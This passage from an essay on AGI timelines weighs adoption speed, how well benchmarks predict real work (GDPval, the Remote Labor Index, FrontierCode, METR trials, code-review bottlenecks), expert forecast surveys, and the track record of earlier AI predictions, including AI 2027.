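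Events in mathematics fit the first half of this account. OpenAI released its 372 papers all at once, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expects that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas, which takes time, but says that letting AI understand and apply them as well would avoid that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale depends on people remaining the slow step. A human-equivalent AI could take over some of the work of building products and reorganising companies, but it could not vote on a new law or give a hospital's consent.

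Programmers have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Karpathy and others reversed their way of working in about a month. But software is an easy case, because a programmer can install an agent in minutes, undo its mistakes and use it without a regulator's approval. The transition could be very fast in software and still be slow in medicine or law.

Slow adoption is a reason to expect AGI after 2030 only if the definition of AGI includes adoption. A system could meet a definition based on ability by matching the 90th-percentile professional in 2029, even if most companies still employed the professionals. LEAP requires the AI to be on sale, so slow product development could delay AGI under that definition, but slow uptake by customers could not. Whether a system counts as an Automated Coder depends on what an AI company would prefer, and AI companies adopt AI faster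 than any others.

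## Whether success on tests carries over to real work

Forecasters who expect AGI soon and those who expect it later mostly accept the same test scores but disagree about what the scores imply for jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system works out unfamiliar games. When Epoch AI gave the same model ordinary tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, the model met only about 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For most definitions of AGI, how quickly models improve at such tasks matters more than any further gain in mathematics.

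### Why test scores mislead in both directions

Tests overstate how well AI can do a job when they leave out the parts of the job it is worst at. One of these is working out what somebody wants. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that asks for a faster version of a software library. The instructions list the features to leave out, name the version the result must match, and require it to run at least 5,000 times faster. At work, a manager is more likely to say that a page loads slowly and ask someone to look into it.

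Test designers also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so tests over-represent what models have practised. Most tests involve no colleagues and no project history. In a real company, an odd-looking line of code may be there because a customer complained three years ago, and an engineer needs to know that before deleting it.

A model may have seen a test's answers during training. To avoid this, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8% on ten tasks, with eight attempts at each. Because there were so few tasks, and they may have been harder than public ones, the low score doesn't show how much seeing answers in training inflates other results.

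Tests can also understate what AI can do. A model with poor tools may fail at work it could do with better ones, and a test with a small budget may stop an agent that an employer would pay to keep running. Studies of real work take months, so they often describe models that developers have already replaced. Few tests measure how often a competent person would fail by the same standard.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

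OpenAI's GDPval resembles a job more than an exam does, but its tasks are still neatly defined. It has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026). For a published subset of 220 tasks, professionals in the same field compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*.

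In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 later reached 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking beats experts in 70.9% of professional tasks*. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 are both old models by the standards of late 2026.

Part of the early success came from presentation, as Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at formatting and slide layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that the model won 48% of comparisons involving PowerPoint files, but only 14% of those involving plain text. A grader who sees only the finished document also can't tell how the model would have handled a client who changed the brief.

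The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers did for money. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That averages about 25 hours per project, and the average project paid about $600. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if a client would find its version at least as good.

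The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of this gain came from better tools. The Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two creators, says in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that it paired the newer models with stronger agent software.

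The freelance projects are long, and many require computer-aided design, video or audio, which language models handle badly. This may explain why the success rate is only 16%, compared with 71% on GDPval, even though the lower figure belongs to the newer model. The index is a better measure of whether AI can do all remote work than of whether it can do a lawyer's or an accountant's. Poor performance in design, video and audio still matters under a definition as broad as LEAP's.

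Epoch's own tasks are closer to an ordinary office job because the models have to gather the context themselves. In February, AI failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff. The newer models clearly did better, but none met that standard, and neither did Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra when Hong tested them in November.

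A draft article that meets 65% of the requirements may need only ten minutes of editing if its ending is weak, but it is worthless if it was built on the wrong dataset. Eleven tasks at one organisation are also too few to estimate how much office work AI could do. They are still useful evidence because the people judging the results would have to use them.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

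Software is the field where AI's success on tests should be most likely to carry over to real work. FrontierCode measures whether the people who maintain a project would accept an AI's changes to it. More than 20 leading open-source developers wrote the tasks and marking criteria from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions deliberately leave things out. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, a thorough agent should fix both.

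FrontierCode 2.0 was released in October 2026 with larger changes and stricter criteria than the previous edition. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on both editions, but its score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Weaker models lost much more. Kimi K3, for example, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison.

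The 49.1% is an average score, so it doesn't show what share of the model's changes maintainers would accept. A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the marks. A model could score about 49% if half its changes were almost perfect and the rest scored zero, or if 60% met the essential criteria and those earned 82% of the marks on average.

The benchmark is strict enough that many human contributors would also score well below 100%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in that code. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has an interest in which abilities customers look for. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says there is not enough information to verify the previous edition.

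### METR's trials with experienced developers

A trial can measure how much AI helps people at work, which differs from how much it can do alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for which METR recruited 16 developers in early 2025. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took about 20% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

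This result became the most famous evidence that AI's benefits were an illusion, but it comes from early 2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well. METR began a larger trial that August. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports its results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

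METR (2026) considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part in a study that would sometimes forbid AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also admitted keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most. Suppose a developer withholds one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for each of those. If AI saves 6% of the time on the others, the trial result is 6%, but the developer saves about 15% across all tasks.

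*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that remained. The gain averaged 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. Developers therefore had some idea of where AI would help, as the selection argument requires, but the gain was not enormous even on those tasks. These results cannot test the much larger gains that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026, because those gains depend on models released after the trial.

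### The bottleneck at code review

Writing code faster helps a company only if more software reaches its customers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined whether AI coding tools have this effect, using records from Jellyfish, which makes software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compared firms that adopted the tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

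In the August version, which covers 718 firms, adopting AI agents raised lines of code by 30% but did not significantly raise finished work. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update that covers about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026. In the update, finished work rose by 13.7%, a result on the border of statistical significance.

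In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Successive AI tools together increased saved changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. The table shows the study's figures, as reported by IT Brew, for agents that edit code alongside a developer. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for review.

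| Measure | Firms that adopted AI agents | GitHub developers working alongside agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% | +741% |
| Pull requests | +36% | +65% |
| Finished work | +14% (tasks completed) | +20% (releases) |

The increases in code differ so much partly because the firms' figures include engineers who hardly use the tools. The increases in finished work differ much less.

Chen and Stratton trace much of the loss to review, where another engineer reads a change before it goes into the product. According to Woodruff, the time from submitting a change to approval rose 56%, and reviewers made 39% more comments on each change. Firms moved people from writing code to checking it. Bug reports did not rise significantly, so the reviewers were apparently catching the extra mistakes. But firms that pay to track their engineers may be more careful than most.

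A simple calculation shows how much one slow step can matter. Suppose writing takes 80% of the time in a software project and review takes 20%. AI makes the writing ten times faster and leaves review unchanged:

new time = 0.80 / 10 + 0.20 = 0.28

speed-up = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Review now takes 71% of the remaining time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would be only five times faster. If review took 50% longer because the new code was harder to check, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to about 2.6. If AI instead doubled the speed of review, the speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 5.6, more than the 4.8 gained by making the writing another ten times faster.

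Chen and Stratton's simulations support the same conclusion over a longer period. In Woodruff's account, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does.

People disagree about whether firms should remove the bottleneck of human code review. *Level Up!*, a 2026 study of code review, contrasts those who consider it an obstacle with those who want people to stay accountable at every step. OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have already built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the agents had written.

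Some evidence suggests that firms could safely relax their review of AI-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that their changes to popular projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's did, and showed signs of security problems no more often. But the agents may have been given small, well-defined tasks. Many teams may also be reviewing less without having decided to. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI in which 31% more changes went into products without any review when organisations used AI most.

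Whether the review bottleneck is evidence against early AGI depends on its cause. Reviewers may read every line out of habit, in which case the delay is an adoption problem and the AI may already be better than its effect on output suggests. But if they do so because the code contains errors and has to be sent back, the AI is not yet equal to the engineers whose work it is doing. The additional comments and revisions in Chen and Stratton's data favour the second explanation, at least for models up to the middle of 2026. A human-equivalent AI could also do the reviewing, so a lasting shortage of reviewers would be a sign that no such AI was in use.

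### Scientists' untested ideas

Scientists report a similar shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The researchers also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output, and a drift towards safer questions.

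Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, but it is the scientists' own estimate. Such estimates can be wrong. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The backlog is more informative because it suggests where the saved time stops helping. A chemist who gets ten promising molecules a day instead of one still has to make each one in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science policymakers and funders.

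Slow experiments affect the date of AGI's benefits more than the date of AGI itself, because a system could match a scientist's thinking without making experiments any faster. But choosing which of 500 hypotheses to test is mental work, and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses suggests that AI does not yet do this well enough for scientists to rely on it.

### Firms and the whole economy

Broader measurements show smaller effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early that year. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

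Use of AI, particularly agents, has grown quickly since then. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures don't measure whether the agents completed the tasks.

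Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews from November at 58 companies that use Claude. Few had laid people off because of AI, but many were hiring less. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which takes time, as the "normal technology" view predicts.

Adoption can also be quick when someone else does the reorganising. A large Chinese online marketplace built generative AI into the software its sellers already used. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that adopting it raised small sellers' monthly sales by 51.6%. The sellers did not have to redesign anything, and most were too small to have layers of approval. The result shows that AI can have large effects on whole businesses without being anywhere near AGI, so economic effects are an unreliable test of whether AGI has arrived.

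National statistics show little effect from AI so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May.

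This is weak evidence about what AI can do. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or less than half a percentage point a year, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a gain of that size. The figure also covers building sites, restaurants and hospitals. As Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, and such a system could exist for some time before it measurably raised national productivity.

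### What each position predicts for 2027 to 2029

The positions on timing predict different patterns in these measurements. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Position | Expected pattern | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | Results on untidy work follow test scores after a year or two. By 2029, agents complete most freelance projects and their code needs little review. | The best freelance score is still below 50% at the end of 2028, although time horizons have kept doubling. |
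| AI speeds up AI research | AI companies stop depending on human engineers and reviewers in 2027 or 2028, and other office work follows soon after. | At the end of 2028, human review still holds up research at AI companies, or automated research has brought no faster progress in other fields. |
| AI lacks important abilities | Agents get much better at self-contained projects, but not at jobs that depend on months of experience. | An AI system holds an ordinary office job for a year, improves with practice and needs no more supervision than a colleague. |
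| Adoption is slow | Very capable systems exist, but most organisations change slowly and productivity growth stays near 2%. | US productivity grows by more than 4% a year for several years, or hospitals and courts reorganise around AI within two years. |

The freelance index could provide an early answer. The odds of success rose about 7.5-fold in the eight months between the index's first result and Fable 5's. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would succeed at half the projects in early 2027 and at 90% by that autumn. This is a crude extrapolation from two results, and better agent software produced part of the gain. But a score still around 20% at the end of 2027 would seriously weaken the case for expecting broad AGI by 2029.

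A score of 90% would be less of a problem for Patel and others who think AI needs to learn on the job. Each project is self-contained and takes a person about 25 hours, so an agent can succeed without remembering the last client. A much more direct test would be to have the same agent repeat Epoch's office tasks over six months and check whether it needed fewer corrections in the sixth month than in the first.

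## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

In large surveys, experts put AGI around the middle of the century. Two smaller groups that follow AI closely expect even more capable systems by about 2028. Some of the gap comes from how the questions were worded and when people answered them. The rest is real disagreement, and one way to weigh it is to check whose earlier forecasts came true.

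### The main group forecasts

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

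Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It uses the same term to mean something much harder to achieve, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 it fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance of such machines in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

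Forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when researchers answered a question about the full automation of labour instead, their median date was more than 69 years later. But jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. The respondents had probably not worked out in detail what either milestone would involve.

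Also in 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters, about 30 people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. Five specialists in the subject gave 9% and 46%.

LEAP began work in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the eighth wave of forecasts, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. Both groups' forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

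Two forecasts from November 2026 give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
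| Four groups of experts | 2012–13 | Machines can do most human jobs | 50% by 2040–2050 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
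| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

Stricter definitions can't explain why the surveys give later dates than the last two rows, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks would have nearly all the abilities that LEAP requires. Timing might explain a little more. LEAP's experts answered about six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some would presumably give earlier dates now.

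### Why LEAP's 2050 is not a plain date for AGI

Without the assumption that the panel will eventually agree, the experts' estimated chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20%. If that chance were spread evenly over the years from 2026, the chance of AGI before 2030 would be about 5%. It would be lower if the yearly chance rises over time, so the typical expert on the panel evidently considers AGI before 2030 very unlikely.

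The question also requires more than half the panel to agree that AGI exists. Agreement could take years, judging by the dispute over whether current models already qualify. Under LEAP's broad definition, doubters would have a reason to keep disagreeing if a system fell short in a single occupation.

The definition's limit on cost could add a further delay. If the first system that can do the work costs 50 times as much as human labour, and its price halves every year, it would take a little over three years to reach LEAP's limit of five times the cost of human labour. But even if agreement and cost together added ten years, the experts' median date for a capable system would still be around 2040.

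A median also does not show how much forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between people. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average, so the disagreement is mostly within these professions.

In LEAP's first wave, experts considered three scenarios for 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would choose each one. The average estimate was 23% for the "rapid" scenario, which comes closest to what the leaders of AI companies were predicting, and 28% for the "slow" one. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. An estimated share is different from a probability, just as a pollster who expects a candidate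 to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

### Forecasts of progress were mostly too slow

It is too early to score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many forecasters also made predictions about benchmarks and revenue for dates that have now passed. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Some of the forecasts were his own, since he had joined LEAP in August 2025.

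| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in spring 2026 |
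| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an earlier study also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

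The largest miss was in mathematics. The estimate of 2054 comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Murphy and colleagues had asked LEAP for the chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter of the experts put it below 30%. Todd had given only a 7% chance by December 2027.

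One reason for such errors is that people tend to extend benchmark scores in a straight line. Todd realised that a jump from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and he had not allowed for this. Suppose a model answers 2% of questions correctly, and the odds of a correct answer double every six months:

- After six months, the score is about 4%.
- After a year and a half, it is 14%.
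- After three years, it is 57%.

Someone who saw the score rise by two points in the first six months and expected the same rise every six months would predict 14% after three years. That forecast would be too low by a factor of four, even though the model was improving at a steady rate.

Todd's other explanation is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. That acceleration, which was mostly in fields with checkable answers, probably accounts for several of the six misses in the table, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence.

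The miss on AI-assisted work is particularly weak evidence. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that the starting level in November 2024 was 2%, but a later version of the same research put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. The forecast of 4% and the outcome of 5.7% both fall within that range.

Some benchmark forecasts were too high. Respondents to a forecasting survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Todd may also have been too optimistic in expecting the leading AI companies to have annual revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

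The forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave also look too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would be able to do software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. But a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes appeared before the survey closed. Reaching eight hours from there takes log₂(8 / 3.1), or about 1.4, more doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, that would happen in early 2027. For the experts to be right about 2030, the doubling time would have to rise to roughly three years.

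An expert could make that mistake and still be right to expect AGI in 2050, because the obstacle to AGI might be something that software tasks don't test. But anyone who chose 2050 because they assumed slow progress on such tasks now has a reason to revise that date.

Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now, and they were right. But this was easier to predict, because national output rarely departs far from its usual growth within 18 months. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI would have been right too. The result supports the view that adoption is slow, but it is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do whole jobs.

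### How the authors of AI 2027 graded their scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI progress month by month, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. It expresses the results as a pace, where 100% means events happened as fast as in the scenario.

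Overall, the pace was about 65%. The measures varied a lot:

- **Coding benchmark:** the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
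- **Computing power:** growth was mostly on pace, but the authors thought that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.
- **Time horizons:** progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

The last item shows how much a grade can depend on what counts as the prediction. The method of averaging matters too. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% for the median prediction, but they considered that a worse measure.

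The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by a given pace shows how many months after publication the same events would happen at that pace.

| Pace | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
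| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

If the pace stayed at 65%, both milestones would still arrive before 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect it to, because growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would probably slow. After accounting for both this slowdown and the speedup from AI's help with research, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They later raised the grade. By July 2026, preliminary data suggested a pace of about 75%, and Todd cites a newer estimate of 70–90%. By September, the largest AI company had annualised revenue of about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

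In February, the speed-up that AI gave to software research was one of the measures behind the scenario's schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that it was five months ahead. AI research may have accelerated sharply in those nine months, but either estimate could be wrong, since nobody can measure this speed-up directly.

The scenario's most important claim, that AI will soon take over AI research, concerns 2027, so the good grades also leave it untested. The scenario's predictions for 2025 were mainly about existing trends, and someone who didn't believe that claim could have made most of them.

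### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Since publishing the scenario, he has moved his forecasts later and then earlier again. He has also given dates for several different milestones, and only dates for the same milestone are comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 as the most likely year, with a somewhat later median |
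| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but they gave more than half of the total probability to later years. Critics who say that Kokotajlo predicted AGI for 2027 and then backed down overlook this difference between a most likely year and a median. News stories that give 2034 as his date rely on a forecast he has since replaced.

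The AI Futures Project explained the move from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This second change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which take just over six months at the new rate. It was based on his impression of the model, and other people who used it might have judged differently.

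Eli Lifland, who began with later dates, also moved his forecast earlier. His median for an Automated Coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

A good forecaster should sometimes raise a forecast and sometimes lower it. If someone gives AGI before 2030 a 40% chance and expects next year's evidence to either raise that to 60% or lower it to 20%, they must consider the two outcomes equally likely. If they thought the rise was more likely, their forecast should already be above 40%. A forecaster who always moves in the same direction is therefore reacting too slowly.

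All three of Kokotajlo's revisions during 2026 were towards earlier dates. This is weak evidence that he was too slow to react to the year's progress, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The size of the revisions is more informative. His median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years in less than eight months, which is a reason not to treat any one of his dates as precise to within a year or two.

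### Forecasts of AGI that came too early

Predictions about AGI have a very different history from predictions about benchmarks. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many failed AGI predictions, including several by founders of the field.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
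| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | A machine far more intelligent than people will probably exist | 2000 |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 39 years instead of ten. The other predictions show that leading AI experts can badly misjudge how close the goal is.

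However, a list like this can't show how often forecasts of AGI are too early. Every forecast of AGI by a date that has already passed was too early, because AGI has not arrived, and nobody can yet identify the forecasts that were too late. If AGI arrived in 2028, the list would look the same today, even though Müller and Bostrom's experts would have been more than ten years too late.

One can still use the history as a starting point. AI research has gone on for about 70 years, counting from the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, without producing AGI under most definitions. A simple rule for events that have never happened, the rule of succession, puts the chance of one in the next m years, after n years without any, at:

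m / (n + m + 1)

With n at 70 and m at 3, the chance of AGI before 2030 is 3/74, or about 4%. The rule doesn't account for anything people have learned about AI in those 70 years, so its estimate is sensible only to someone who considers 2026 no different from 1986. That view is hard to defend because models write most of the code at the companies that build them.

The early forecasters also had much less evidence. Simon had no data on growth in the length of tasks machines could complete. Moravec extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing power, which is the closest precedent for today's extrapolations. Computing power kept growing, but powerful enough hardware did not bring humanlike abilities by 2010. Forecasters who extend time horizons to 2029 take a similar risk, because they may be right about the horizons but wrong about how long a horizon an AI needs to do a job.

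Company leaders have made more recent predictions that missed. Of 11 well-known forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks, five had come due by September 2026 and only one had come true. That one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
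- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025.

Counting hits and misses doesn't show how wrong each forecast was. Radiologists are still at work long after Hinton's deadline, but Amodei may have been only a little early. *2025 in ai predictions*, a collection of forecasts that came due that year, says he was probably wrong but that the true share of code written by AI could have been quite high. Andrej Karpathy, for example, handed most of his coding to agents that December.

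Todd judges company leaders more kindly, partly because he considers how far off their predictions were. In his view, what they expected in six months generally happened within six to 18 months. He also credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with being one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

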